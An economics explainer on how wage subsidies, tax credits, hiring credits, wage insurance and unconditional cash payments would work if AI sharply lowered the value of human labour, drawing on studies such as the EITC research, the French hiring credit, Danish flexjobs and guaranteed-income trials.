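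Demand is flat only for work that machines can do completely and that firms can automate without driving up the price of machines. If AI chips were scarce, a mass departure of workers would make chips more expensive to rent, and wages would rise a little. Jobs that still need people are closer to the textbook case. Suppose the government subsidizes hairdressers' wages, and their customers respond to prices as little as the average Hungarian firm's customers did. If wages are a salon's only cost, D is about 0.1. With an S of 0.75, hairdressers keep about 12 cents of each dollar. Competing salons pass the other 88 cents on as cheaper haircuts, so the money that the textbook assigns to employers goes mostly to customers. If displaced office workers are eager to train as hairdressers, S is larger and hairdressers keep less.

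### What changes if employers can set wages

The flat-demand result also assumes that competition pushes the wage up to the machine's cost. But the example worker's employer pays only 70% of what her hour is worth, so in the partial fall it pays her $8.40 and keeps $3.60 per hour.

Suppose the number of people willing to work for a firm depends on their take-home pay, with the elasticity of 2.3 from the first example. The firm chooses the wage w that maximizes (v − w)(w + s)^ε, where v is the value of an hour, s is now the subsidy in dollars an hour and ε is the elasticity. The solution is w = (εv − s)/(1 + ε), which here is 70% of the value of the hour minus 30% of the subsidy. A $3 subsidy lowers her wage from $8.40 to $7.50. She takes home $10.50, which is $2.10 more than before, and the employer gets the other 90 cents of the subsidy.

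In general, the employer's share is 1/(1 + ε). For elasticities of 2 to 6, the range Azar and Marinescu report, that is 33% to 14%. The Italian estimate falls in this range and the UK one is a little above it, so wage-setting power is a plausible explanation for both. Under full competition with Rothstein's numbers, employers would get 71%. Wage-setting power therefore makes employers' share smaller than in Rothstein's model, as the Economic Policy Institute also expects, but when a machine does the same work at a fixed price, it is the only reason employers get anything.

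A minimum wage becomes useful again here, as long as it is no higher than the machine's cost. If the minimum is $8.40, her employer can't cut her wage when the $3 subsidy arrives, so she takes home $11.40. If it is $12, she takes home $15, but if it is $15, she loses the job because the machine is cheaper.

Kasy's argument for basic income also regains some of its force. If an unconditional payment raises her reservation wage from $8 to $10, her employer has to offer at least $10 to keep her, and will, because it still makes $2 an hour. Unconditional payments could raise her pay this way to at most $12. In the deep fall, her hour is already worth less than her reservation wage, so raising her reservation wage gives her no bargaining power.

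Wage-setting power is most troublesome when the subsidy is large compared with the value of the work. If the work is worth $4 an hour and the subsidy is $11, the formula gives a wage of minus 50 cents, so the employer would do best by charging the worker 50 cents an hour, making $4.50 from work worth $4. Glasner and Ozimek's requirement that employers pay $7.25 from their own funds would prevent this, but only by excluding her job. A minimum of $3.50 would leave her nearly all the subsidy, as long as the government could tell that her work was worth $4 and not $3.

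## Do wage subsidies create jobs?

A wage subsidy creates a job only if it changes what somebody does, no matter who ends up with the money. Suppose a neighbor of the example worker could have the same $14 job but stays home because she won't work for less than $15 an hour. Paying her a subsidy of $2 an hour would get her to take the job, and the employer would gain from hiring her because an hour of her work is worth $20. After the partial fall, the example worker already wants to work, but as long as the law requires $15 for an hour worth $12, only a payment to her employer can get her hired.

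Wage subsidies paid to workers mainly increase the supply of labor, while those paid to employers mainly increase the demand for it. If wages can move freely, either kind increases both, but under a wage floor their effects differ. Most of the research is on payments to workers, and much of it is on American single mothers in the 1990s.

### Single mothers and the EITC

Congress expanded the EITC in 1986 and again, by much more, in 1993. Single women without children got little or nothing from either expansion, so economists have used them as a comparison group for single mothers. Nada Eissa and Jeffrey Liebman found in 1996 that, after the 1986 expansion, the share of single mothers who were in the labor force rose by up to 2.8 percentage points relative to single women without children. Bruce Meyer and Dan Rosenbaum later attributed more than 60% of the rise in single mothers' employment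 between 1984 and 1996 to the EITC and other tax changes.

Kleven (2019), in *The EITC and the Extensive Margin*, disputes these results. The extensive margin is the choice of whether to work at all. The share of single mothers in the labor force was about 14 percentage points lower than that of single women without children in both the late 1960s and the early 1990s. Single mothers then closed the gap in about five years, after which the two groups moved in parallel again. Congress also created or expanded the credit in 1975, 1986, 1990 and 2009, and thirty states added their own, but the gap did not narrow at those times. Kleven analyzed these other reforms in about 500 ways, and the estimated effects were spread evenly around zero.

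Welfare rules also changed in the 1990s, while the economy was booming. Between 1992 and 1996, 38 states got federal permission to tighten their cash welfare programs, for example with time limits and work requirements, and in 1996 Congress imposed similar rules nationwide. Kleven uses family size to separate the effects of welfare reform from those of the credit.

| Number of children | Rise in employment relative to single women without children | Size of the 1993 EITC expansion | Use of cash welfare before the reforms |
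|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 10 points | Smaller | Lowest |
| 2 | About 15 points | Larger | Higher |
| 3 | About 20 points | Same as for two children | Higher still |
| 4 or more | Almost 30 points | Same as for two children | Highest |

Employment rose almost twice as much among mothers of four as among mothers of two, but the two groups should have responded about equally if the credit had caused the rise. Mothers who qualified for the EITC but had little to lose from welfare reform did not go to work in greater numbers. Kleven also finds that, after adjusting for the business cycle, mothers' employment did not rise significantly between the 1993 expansion and the 1996 welfare law in states that had not yet tightened welfare.

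In *Employment Effects of the Earned Income Tax Credit* (2021), Schanzenbach and Strain also studied every federal expansion of the credit since 1975 and found robust evidence that it brings people into work. Kleven replies that their preferred estimates imply implausibly large responses and differ greatly from most results that other reasonable analytical choices would give. Earlier, Hanming Fang and Michael Keane had attributed the rise in employment between 1993 and 2002 in roughly equal parts to the EITC, welfare reform and the economy.

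The pattern by family size is hard to explain without a large role for welfare reform. The EITC may still have had some effect, because a mother who has just lost her welfare check may go to work more readily if work also brings a credit. Kleven accepts that the two policies may have reinforced each other, and that this kind of study measures only short-run responses. But many mothers could not have been responding to the credit, because they didn't know it existed. In interviews in 1993, almost no one who might qualify knew about it, and in 2002 only 58% of low-income families had heard of it.

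Work that a subsidy encourages may also raise later earnings by giving people experience. Neumark and Shirley, in *The Long-Run Effects of the Earned Income Tax Credit*, find that women who had access to a more generous credit while they were unmarried and raising school-age children earned more at age 40. Their sample is small. The gain would also depend on employers still valuing the experience decades later, which they might not if AI could do the work by then.

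### Reported earnings

The credit for an unmarried parent of one child stops growing at earnings of $13,020. In 2010 Emmanuel Saez showed that unusually many taxpayers reported earnings on their tax returns close to the point where the credit first reaches its maximum, a pattern economists call "bunching". Almost all of the bunching came from self-employed people. Employees, whose pay the employer reports to the tax authority, hardly bunched at all.

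Self-employed people can bunch by misreporting their income, without changing how much they work. A parent of one who earned $9,000 cleaning houses qualifies for a $3,060 credit. If she reports $13,020, the credit rises to $4,427 and she owes about $570 more in self-employment tax, so she gains about $800, leaving other credits aside. A parent of one who earned $20,000 gets the full credit either way, but saves about $990 in tax by reporting $13,020.

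In 2013 Raj Chetty, John Friedman and Saez used random tax audits and found that much of the bunching came from misreporting. They then took heavy bunching in a neighborhood as a sign that people there understood the credit well. In those neighborhoods, women were more likely to keep working after the birth of their first child. The difference implies that the number of mothers at work rises by about 0.19% for each 1% rise in the gain from working.

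Kleven objects that this method attributes the whole difference between neighborhoods to the EITC. Bunching was also rare in the early 1990s, so the same method would put the credit's effect around the 1993 expansion close to zero.

### Randomized trials of a larger credit

New York City tested a larger credit for people who get very little from the EITC. In 2013 and 2014, researchers randomly chose which of about 6,000 low-income single adults without dependent children could claim a yearly bonus called Paycheck Plus. The bonus was worth up to $2,000 a year for three years, about four times the largest EITC for such workers, and was available at earnings up to about $30,000, compared with $15,000 for the EITC. *Boosting the Earned Income Tax Credit for Singles* (Miller, Katz and colleagues, 2018) reports the final results. A second trial, with about 4,000 participants in Atlanta, tested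 the same bonus.

In the Paycheck Plus trials, employment rose by 1.8 percentage points in New York and did not rise significantly in Atlanta, according to the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that uses the trials to argue against a larger credit. Kleven considers even the New York figure an upper limit on how much the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) raises employment, because participants probably knew more about Paycheck Plus than most people know about the EITC.

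The effects on income are also disputed. *Paycheck Plus Pays Off for Low-Wage Workers* (NYC Mayor's Office for Economic Opportunity, 2018) emphasizes a fall in severe poverty but also reports no effect on household income or overall poverty. Straight Talk on Evidence, a website that checks how researchers report trials, warns that this fall could be due to chance because the study measured so many outcomes.

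Those who received a bonus got about $1,400 on average. If 400 of every 1,000 eligible people claimed it, the bonuses would cost $560,000 a year. At the New York estimate, 18 more people would have jobs, so each additional worker would cost about $31,000, roughly a year's full-time pay at $15 an hour. The bonus was an expensive way to create jobs, but most of the money went to low-paid people who would have worked anyway, and raising their incomes was one of the program's aims.

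### Paying employers to hire

France subsidized low-wage hiring during the financial crisis. On December 4, 2008, the government announced that firms with fewer than ten employees would pay no social security contributions on anyone they hired at the minimum wage until the end of 2009. This made hiring a minimum-wage worker 12% cheaper. The relief shrank at higher wages and ended at 1.6 times the minimum.

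The credit began on the day the government announced it, so firms could not adjust their size or postpone hiring in advance. *The Effectiveness of Hiring Credits* (Cahuc, Carcillo and Le Barbanchon, 2017) could therefore compare firms that had six to nine employees with slightly larger ones that did not qualify. The credit raised employment significantly and had no effect on wages. An earlier version, *Do Hiring Credits Work in Recessions?*, estimates the net cost to the government at around zero per job created. It also finds no sign that firms replaced existing staff with subsidized hires, and it finds that the credit raised employment more where recruiting was easier.

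Cahuc and colleagues simulated other versions of the French credit and concluded that its effect depended largely on three features. Employers did not expect it, so they had not delayed hiring in order to claim it. It was temporary, so firms had a reason to hire immediately, whereas a permanent credit would also pay for the ordinary replacement hiring that firms do every year. It applied to jobs near the minimum wage, where pay barely responded. If wages had been flexible, part of the credit would have gone into higher pay and employers would have had less reason to hire. The simulations imply that a permanent credit with flexible wages would have cost far more per job.

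After AI reduced the value of work, a $15 minimum wage would keep pay rigid in the same way. But a lasting fall in the value of work would require a lasting subsidy, which employers would soon expect. The French credit would also be too small. It would cut the cost of a $15 hour by 12%, or $1.80, which is enough to save jobs worth at least $13.20 an hour but not the example worker's $12 job.

South Africa is closer to having a lasting shortage of employers. More than half of its young people who want work cannot find it. Since January 2014, firms have been able to reduce their tax bill for each low-paid worker aged 18 to 29 they employ. The maximum reduction was 1,000 rand a month, half the pay of someone earning 2,000 rand, until the government raised it to 1,500 rand in 2022. Vimal Ranchhod and Arden Finn found no significant effect on youth employment in the first six months. Later studies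 of tax records have had mixed results, and any gains seem to have come mostly in smaller firms.

An earlier South African trial had a more hopeful result. James Levinsohn and three colleagues gave randomly chosen young people a voucher that would subsidize any employer who hired them. A year later, voucher holders were about 7 percentage points more likely to have a job than those without, although employers had redeemed only a small share of the vouchers. Part of the gain may have come from voucher holders searching harder or taking jobs they would otherwise have refused. If so, a subsidy meant to increase demand for labor also increased its supply, and some voucher holders may have taken jobs that other applicants would have gotten.

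### What an added job costs

A subsidy usually costs far more per added job than per subsidized job, because it also pays for jobs that would have existed without it. Suppose a group of firms has 1,000 employees and hires 300 people a year, mostly to replace those who leave. Suppose also that a subsidy of $3 an hour, or $6,240 a year per full-time worker, leads the firms to hire 50 more people. If the government subsidizes everyone, it pays for 1,050 workers, or about $131,000 per added job. If it subsidizes only new hires, it pays for 350, or about $44,000 per added job.

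Governments can lower the cost of a wage subsidy by paying only firms that grow, but then a firm that avoids some layoffs gets nothing. *Do Hiring Credits Work in Recessions?* estimates that the best rule for France would have been to pay firms whose staff had grown, or had shrunk by less than 1%.

A fall in the value of work changes this calculation, because fewer of the jobs would exist without the subsidy. In the earlier example, a town has 100 jobs worth between $15 and $35 an hour and a $15 minimum wage, and AI lowers the value of every job by the same percentage. Suppose employers there now receive $3 for every hour anyone works.

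| Fall in the value of work | Jobs that survive without the subsidy | Jobs that the $3 subsidy saves | Yearly cost per job saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75 | 20 | $29,640 |
| 40% | 50 | 25 | $18,720 |
| 60% | 0 | 25 | $6,240 |
| 80% | 0 | 0 | No jobs saved |

After a 25% fall in the value of work, the government subsidizes 95 jobs to save 20. After a 60% fall, the minimum wage would have ended every subsidized job, so the cost per job saved is just the subsidy. After an 80% fall, a $3 subsidy saves no jobs, and the government would have to pay $11 an hour to save the 75 jobs still worth $4 an hour or more. Each would cost $22,880 a year, for work worth between $8,320 and $14,560. In the near-zero case, keeping the example worker's job would cost $30,160 a year for work worth $1,040.

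As the value of work falls, employer subsidies waste less money on jobs that would have existed anyway, but a growing share of each payment covers the difference between what the worker earns and the value of what she produces.

### Subsidies with no end date

Denmark has paid such a difference for decades. Since 1998, people whose ability to work is permanently and substantially reduced have been able to take a "flexjob", a job with adjusted duties or hours that the government subsidizes for as long as the person needs it. Since a 2013 reform, the employer has paid only for the work the person gets done, and the municipality has added to the worker's income. If someone works 12 hours a week at half the usual speed, the employer pays for six hours.

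Nabanita Datta Gupta and Mona Larsen compared people with long-term disabilities who could get a flexjob with similar people who could not. They estimated in 2010 that the program raised employment in the eligible group by 33 percentage points, from a starting rate of 44%, a far larger effect than any from the EITC or the French credit. The program did not noticeably reduce the number of people who moved onto disability pensions, which suggests that many participants would otherwise have been in ordinary jobs, or out of work without a pension. The two groups were not randomly assigned, and some employers may have moved existing staff into flexjobs, so the program could have added far fewer jobs than estimated.

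Flexjobs fit the deep fall in the value of work better than the hiring credits do. The subsidy has no deadline, and it varies with each person's output, so an employer pays little for someone who produces little. If an hour of the example worker's time is worth $4 and the usual wage is $15, her employer would pay 27% of the usual wage.

But Danish officials judge a person's capacity against what other workers can do. AI could cut the value of the example worker's hour to $4 without making her slower than her colleagues, and she would count as fully productive and get no flexjob. A program for workers displaced by AI would have to measure what the work sells for, or what it would cost to have a machine do it. That price could change every few months and vary between firms. Employers would also have a reason to understate it, because they would get a larger subsidy for less valuable work.

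### Insurance against lower pay

Someone who loses a job to AI may find another that pays less. Wage insurance covers part of the difference for a limited time. Until 2022, the U.S. Trade Adjustment Assistance program provided it to some people who had lost their jobs to foreign competition. Workers who were at least 50 when they found new work could get half the difference between their old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years, if the new job paid no more than $50,000 a year. A worker who went from $24 an hour to $16 would get $4 an hour and reach the $10,000 limit after a little over a year.

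*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) used records of 76,500 workers at about 1,000 firms to compare people who lost their jobs just after turning 50 with people who were slightly younger. Other rules also change at 50, notably for disability benefits, so the study subtracted the gap between the same age groups among workers whose applications to the program the government had rejected.

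Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years, but the effect faded to zero after four years. Over those four years they earned about $18,000 more, not counting the insurance payments, compared with average earnings of $68,630 for workers who narrowly missed eligibility. Most of the gain came because they spent about three months less out of work after losing their jobs. They did not end up in worse jobs, and they did not change industries more often, although some advocates had hoped they would. Hyman and colleagues calculate that the government got back more than it spent, through higher tax receipts and lower unemployment benefits.

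The younger workers had to take part in training to keep their extended unemployment benefits, which may have delayed their return to work. Simulations by Hyman and colleagues suggest that this alternative to wage insurance made little difference to the result. But a smaller study of Virginia by Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (2021), found that wage insurance and training may have similar long-run effects on employment and earnings.

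Wage insurance speeds up the return to work partly by making people willing to accept lower pay. If the insurance covers half the gap between the old wage and the new one, the worker takes home the average of the two. The example worker earned $14 an hour, so if she needs to take home at least $8, she would accept any wage of at least $2 while the insurance lasts. In a deep fall with no minimum wage, a job that paid her $4 would bring in $9. But she would reach the $10,000 limit in just under a year, and the $4 wage alone would be too low for her to stay. With a $15 minimum wage, no legal job would pay her less than she earned before, so the insurance would pay her nothing.

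A larger program might not perform as well. Fewer than 0.3% of people who filed new unemployment claims were eligible for wage insurance, so they could find jobs without noticeably reducing the number left for others. If millions of people had it, some would take jobs that would otherwise have gone to other applicants. In a large French trial of job-search help, Bruno Crépon and colleagues found that participants' gains came partly at the expense of other job seekers, especially where the labor market was weak. An earlier Canadian program paid displaced workers 75% of their lost wages but had only modest effects. Hyman and colleagues cite its evaluators, who concluded from a survey that the main barrier was finding suitable full-time work within the 26 weeks allowed.

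Hyman and colleagues found no difference in the effects of wage insurance between areas with high and low unemployment. That is encouraging, but even the worst-hit American areas had many more employers looking for workers than there would be if machines did most work cheaply.

Several organizations have proposed similar insurance for workers displaced by AI. Robert Litan, who first proposed wage insurance with a coauthor in 1986, published a costed plan, *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, with the Brookings Institution in 2026. Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* would create federal wage insurance for middle-aged and older workers, for whom retraining may not restore lost income.

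Other plans reserve wage insurance for milder disruption. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends it if unemployment reaches 5% and makes expanded unemployment insurance the priority at 10%. *Resilient by Design* proposes wage insurance and retraining for a short-lived rise in unemployment, and an income guarantee if joblessness is widespread and lasting. The research supports this approach, because the American program helped people find jobs that employers were already offering.

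### When too few employers want to hire

Whether there is a shortage of employers depends on the wage. The table shows the smallest hourly subsidy that would create a job for the example worker, assuming that employers compete fully and that her reservation wage is $8.

| Case | Value of an hour's work | With a $15 floor, paid to the worker | With a $15 floor, paid to the employer | With no floor, paid to either |
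|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial fall | $12.00 | No amount works | $3.00 | None needed |
| Deep fall | $4.00 | No amount works | $11.00 | $4.00 |
| Near-zero case | $0.50 | No amount works | $14.50 | $7.50 |

With the minimum wage in place, the EITC, Paycheck Plus and wage insurance would not create her job, however generous they were. They could even make it harder for her to find another. If the minimum wage limits the number of jobs and a tax credit persuades more people to look for work, each newcomer who is hired takes a job someone else would have had.

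Payments to employers would still work under a minimum wage if they covered the whole gap between that wage and the value of the work. None of the broad hiring credits comes close to $11 an hour, and the evidence from France concerns jobs that were almost worth creating without a subsidy. Denmark's flexjobs are the best evidence that subsidized employers will hire people whose output is worth much less than their pay. But flexjobs serve a small share of the Danish workforce, and most other workers are worth their full wage to employers and pay the taxes that fund the program.

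Without the minimum wage, a subsidy paid to either the employer or the worker would create the job at a much lower cost, but the worker would lose the amount saved. In the deep fall, an $11 subsidy with the minimum wage leaves her $7 an hour better off than if she had stayed at home, while a $4 subsidy without it creates the job but leaves her no better off.

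## What happens when people get money without having to work?

A government could also give the example worker money whether or not she works. People tend to take more time off when an unconditional payment makes them richer, which economists call the income effect. A negative income tax also reduces what people gain from each hour of work. But cash can also help people work, by paying for childcare, a car or a longer search for a suitable job. Researchers have been measuring the net effect on work since 1968.

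### Negative income taxes, 1968 to 1982

The US government ran four negative income tax experiments: one in New Jersey and Pennsylvania, one in rural Iowa and North Carolina, one in Gary, Indiana, and one in Seattle and Denver. They had 8,700 participants in all (Corinth and Mayhew 2026, *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*). Experimenters randomly assigned low-income families to a comparison group or to one of several payment plans. The plans guaranteed incomes from about half the poverty line to well above it, and payments typically fell by 30 to 70 cents for each dollar a family earned. Most plans lasted three years, but some families in Seattle and Denver were on five-year plans.

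On average, people in the plans worked less. In 1985, the economist Philip Robins compared the four experiments and estimated the reduction at about two weeks of full-time work a year for husbands, three weeks for wives and single mothers, and four weeks for young people.

Some of that reduction probably never happened. If a plan takes back half of earnings, a family that hides $1,000 of pay gets an extra $500, and the hidden job looks like lost work. Researchers later compared the earnings that families in Gary, Seattle and Denver had reported with what employers had reported to the state, and found a smaller drop in work for some groups. Families with little to gain from their plan were also more likely to leave the experiments, so those who stayed were no longer a random sample. New Jersey made welfare more generous for two-parent families soon after its experiment began, which improved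 the benefits available to the comparison group.

The experiments are therefore good evidence that people worked less, but weak evidence of how much less. Families in Seattle and Denver who were promised payments for five years cut their work more than those promised payments for three, so a permanent payment might have had a larger effect.

### Trials in the United States, Germany and Finland

Recipients in recent trials have had no reason to hide earnings, because they keep the whole payment whatever they earn. Researchers could also check people's answers against employers' records. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024; results revised January 2026) evaluated a trial in Texas and Illinois that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, helped fund. *Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) studied a smaller German trial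 funded by private donors. *Removing Welfare Traps* (Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen, 2021) evaluated an experiment by the Finnish government.

| | Texas and Illinois | Germany | Finland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | $1,000 a month | €1,200 a month | €560 a month, replacing unemployment benefits |
| Length | 3 years, from November 2020 | 3 years, from 2021 | 2 years, from January 2017 |
| Recipients | 1,000 low-income people aged 21 to 40 | 107 people aged 21 to 40 who lived alone | 2,000 unemployed people aged 25 to 58 |
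| Comparison group | 2,000 people who got $50 a month | 1,580 people who got no monthly payment | Other people on the same benefits |
| Effect on employment | −4.1 percentage points | −0.3 points (not significant) | +1.5 days of work in the first year (not significant) |
| Effect on weekly hours | −1.3 | −1.3 (not significant) | Not reported |
| Effect on income, not counting the payment | −$1,800 a year | −€54 a month in take-home pay (not significant) | Not reported |
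| Wellbeing | Higher in the first year only | Higher throughout and 18 months afterward | Higher, in a survey that few people answered |

The American employment figure combines data from interviews and from employers' records. In the interviews, recipients were 2.3 percentage points less likely to have a job than the comparison group, but in the records they were 6.6 points less likely. The records leave out some contract and gig work, although Vivalt and colleagues found no sign that recipients had moved into it.

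Recipients' partners also cut their hours, by about as much as the recipients did. For each dollar of the payment, household income excluding the payment fell by about 28 cents, and the recipient's own income by about 16 cents. If the example worker responded like the average recipient, a payment of $12,000 a year would lead her to earn $1,920 less, which is 137 hours of work at $14. Few people would cut their work by exactly that amount, because the drop came mostly from people having no job, and much less from people working shorter weeks.

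Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure. Their spells without work averaged 8.6 months, compared with 7.8 in the comparison group, but the longer searches did not lead to better jobs. Their average wage was 13 cents an hour lower, and the confidence interval excludes a gain of more than 58 cents. This is some evidence against Kasy's argument that people with an income to fall back on can get better offers. But paying 1,000 people across 19 counties gives employers no reason to raise what they offer everyone.

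The effect on work grew in the second and third years, then shrank as the payments neared their end and recipients looked harder for jobs. A smaller effect remained after the payments stopped, but it could have been due to chance. The lost earnings reduced tax revenue by about 4 cents for each dollar paid out.

The German study had only 107 recipients, so its employment estimate has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points in either direction. That range includes the American estimate, though the two look very different. German recipients were 5.1 points less likely to work full-time than the comparison group and 3.0 points more likely to work part-time. Lost taxes and social insurance contributions came to about 7.5% of the money paid.

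Bernhard and colleagues also asked people what take-home pay would persuade them to accept a new job. Recipients said €2,424 a month on average and the comparison group said €2,497, a difference that could be due to chance. So an unconditional payment might not raise the example worker's reservation wage from $8 to $10, though the earlier calculations assumed it would. But most of the Germans already had jobs, and they all knew that the money would stop after three years.

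The two trials' results differ more sharply on wellbeing. Gains in life satisfaction and mood had faded by the second year in the American trial but lasted in the German one. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025, updated March 2026) reports that German recipients scored 0.38 standard deviations above the comparison group on a combined index of mental health and wellbeing during the payments, and 0.36 above it 18 months after the last one.

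Bohmann and colleagues suggest that the money helped recipients more in Germany because each of them lived alone and controlled all of it, while American recipients lived in households of three on average. Germany also has broader health insurance and a stronger safety net. Another possible reason is that the Germans saved about a third of their payments, while the Americans saved almost nothing, so the Germans still had savings when the payments ended.

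Finland's experiment tested incentives more than extra income. The new payment was about as large as the benefits it replaced, so people without work were no richer. But they no longer had to look for a job, and they kept the whole payment if they found one. Under the old rules, a job paying €2,000 a month left the average unemployed person about €690 better off. The experiment raised that gain to €1,150.

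Despite the larger reward, recipients worked only 1.5 days more in the first year than the comparison group, which averaged 49 days. In the second year they worked 6.6 days more, but by then the government had tightened the rules for ordinary unemployment benefits, which affected the two groups differently. Verho and colleagues think many recipients may have lacked the skills for jobs that paid enough to make the new incentive matter.

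Finnish recipients reported better wellbeing than the comparison group, but only 31% of recipients and 20% of the comparison group answered the survey. Finland's Ministry of Social Affairs and Health therefore says it is not certain that the payment caused the difference.

### What 122 American pilots add

Many American cities have run pilots. Corinth and Mayhew, of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, counted 122 pilots that began between 2017 and 2025 and paid $481 million to more than 40,000 people. Thirty of the pilots assigned people at random and published results on employment. On average, employment rose by 0.8 percentage points in these thirty but fell by 3.2 points in the four with at least 500 recipients.

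The four large pilots deserve far more weight than the smaller ones. Half of the thirty pilots had 151 recipients or fewer. With two groups of 151 people and an employment rate of about 50%, chance alone can easily produce an 11-percentage-point gap. The measured effects ranged from −19 to +20 points. The pilots also lost track of 37% of their participants on average.

Even the large pilots have weaknesses. The one in Los Angeles had 3,202 recipients, but it relied on surveys and lost 55% of its sample. It found a 4-point drop in employment, and a pilot in Compton, California, found a 5-point drop. A pilot in Chelsea, Massachusetts, found no change, but it made payments for less than a year. Across the four large pilots, which include the Texas and Illinois trial, a 10% rise in household income went with a 1.8% fall in employment, almost the same ratio as in the Texas and Illinois trial alone.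 All four ran during or soon after the pandemic, when governments were sending households other money and the job market was changing quickly.

### When everyone in a place gets money

Trials that pay a few people in a large city cannot show what happens when their neighbors get money too. If a whole population has more to spend, local shops and services may hire more people, which could make up for those who choose to work less.

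Alaska has paid almost every resident a yearly dividend from its oil wealth since 1982. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022), Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had a similar job market before the dividend began. The share of Alaskans with jobs did not change, and the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. Employment held up better in businesses that sold to local customers than in those that sold outside the state, which supports the idea that spending from the dividend created jobs.

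Robert Feinberg and Daniel Kuehn, whose study Corinth and Mayhew cite, found instead that a 10% rise in income from the dividend reduced work by up to 1.8%. The dividend was only $1,606 in 2019, or $134 a month, so any increase or decrease in work would be hard to detect. Neither study measured wellbeing.

The charity GiveDirectly is running a much longer experiment in rural Kenya. Adults in 44 villages get about $22.50 a month for 12 years, adults in 80 other villages got the same amount for two years, and adults in another 71 got a single payment of about $500. A further 100 villages got nothing. Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues reported in 2023 that, after about two years, people in the villages with payments were working as much in total as people in the villages without them. But they had moved from wage jobs into their own businesses, which had grown in number and earned more.

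At that point, the villages with 12-year payments had received as much money as those with two-year payments, but their businesses had grown more, apparently because the promise of a lasting income encouraged people to invest. During the pandemic, hunger, sickness and depression were somewhat less common where people received payments. In another Kenyan experiment, with one-time payments of about $1,000 per household, Dennis Egger and colleagues estimated that each dollar given raised local economic activity by about $2.50.

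The boost to jobs depends on how much of what people spend goes to wages, which varies with what they buy. If 60 cents of each dollar goes to wages, an extra $1,000 of spending supports $600 of pay. If AI did most of the work and only 10 cents went to wages, the same spending would support $100. Alaska and Kenya also received their money from outside, Alaska from oil buyers and Kenya from foreign donors. A country that taxed its own residents to pay for a basic income would reduce some people's spending while increasing other people's. The taxes would be large, since a basic income of $10,000 a year for every American would cost about $3 trillion a year, according to Quartz's *AI is coming for our jobs*.

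### Lottery winners and lasting income

Large lottery prizes come closer to a lifelong income. Guido Imbens, Donald Rubin and Bruce Sacerdote surveyed people who had won the Massachusetts lottery in the 1980s, when it paid prizes in yearly installments over 20 years. They compared winners of larger and smaller prizes, since chance determines the size of a prize. Each extra dollar of yearly prize money reduced earnings by about 11 cents.

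David Cesarini and colleagues used Swedish records to compare lottery players who had the same chance of winning but won different amounts. Winners' earnings fell immediately and stayed lower for years. Over a lifetime, earnings fell by about 17 cents per dollar won for someone who won at age 20 and 4 cents for someone who won at 60. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and Cesarini later found lasting gains in life satisfaction among Swedish winners.

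Mikhail Golosov and colleagues found a much larger effect among American lottery winners, whose earnings fell by 52 cents for each extra dollar of unearned income. Roughly half of that drop came from people who stopped working.

The estimates differ partly because researchers have to convert a one-time prize into yearly income. Suppose someone wins $100,000 and then earns $2,000 a year less. If the winner spreads the money over 25 years, it provides $4,000 a year, ignoring interest, and earnings fall by 50 cents per dollar of that yearly income. If the winner spends it over ten years, it provides $10,000 a year, and earnings fall by 20 cents per dollar. Golosov and colleagues could not observe how fast winners spent their prizes, so they relied on a standard theory of saving.

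Vivalt and colleagues measured spending directly and found that recipients spent almost all of a three-year payment as it arrived, although the same theory predicted they would save about 90% of it for later. American lottery winners also had higher incomes than the people a basic income would mainly help. In Texas and Illinois, recipients above the poverty line cut their earnings more than poorer ones, so the 52-cent figure is probably too high for low-paid workers.

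Under the Massachusetts estimate, the example worker would earn $1,320 less a year if she received a lasting payment of $12,000 a year, which equals about 94 hours of work at $14 an hour. Under the estimate by Golosov and colleagues, she would earn $6,240 less, which equals about 446 hours, or 11 weeks of full-time work.

### Why the results may not carry over to a world with little paid work

Everyone in these studies lived in an economy that still paid for human labor. Average household income in the American comparison group was about $29,900 before the trial and $48,200 during it, as the job market recovered from the pandemic. Recipients who quit could expect to find another job at a normal wage, and those who kept working gained a lot from it, but neither would be true if the value of work collapsed.

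The table compares a $12,000 payment with what the example worker could earn in a full-time year. As before, her employer pays her 70% of the value of each hour she works, and there is no wage floor.

| Case | Hourly wage | Full-time yearly pay | $12,000 payment as a share of that pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $14.00 | $29,120 | 41% |
| Partial fall | $8.40 | $17,472 | 69% |
| Deep fall | $2.80 | $5,824 | 206% |
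| Near-zero case | $0.35 | $728 | 1,648% |

The payments raised household income by about 40% in Texas and Illinois and by 46% to 110% in Germany. The partial fall is within that range, but no trial in a rich country has offered people twice what they could earn from a full-time job.

The payment could then have almost no effect on work or a very large one. The example worker has other income and won't work for less than $8 an hour, so if wages fell far below that, she would stay home with or without the payment. Someone with nothing else to live on might take a job at $2.80 an hour and quit as soon as the payment arrived. The average effect would depend on how many people were in each position, which we cannot learn from the existing trials. Society would also lose less from each hour not worked than it does today.

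The length of the payments matters too. People have a reason to keep working during a three-year payment, because anyone who quits has to find another job when it ends. The Seattle and Denver results and the larger lottery estimates suggest that a permanent payment would reduce work more. But Kenya's 12-year payments encouraged people to start businesses more than a temporary payment of the same size did. If AI could do whatever a new small business might offer, people would have less reason to invest a lasting income in one.

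Paying everyone in a country could also raise wages for people who keep working, except in jobs that machines could do cheaply. If many home care aides quit and machines could not replace them, families would have to offer higher pay, and some aides would come back. The drop in work would then be smaller than the trials predict, and care would cost more.

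## Is a job worth more than its pay?

When the value of the example worker's hour falls to $4, someone has to top up her wage or she will stay home. Her work would produce little, so the case for the top-up has to rest on other benefits of working, such as better health or a stronger family.

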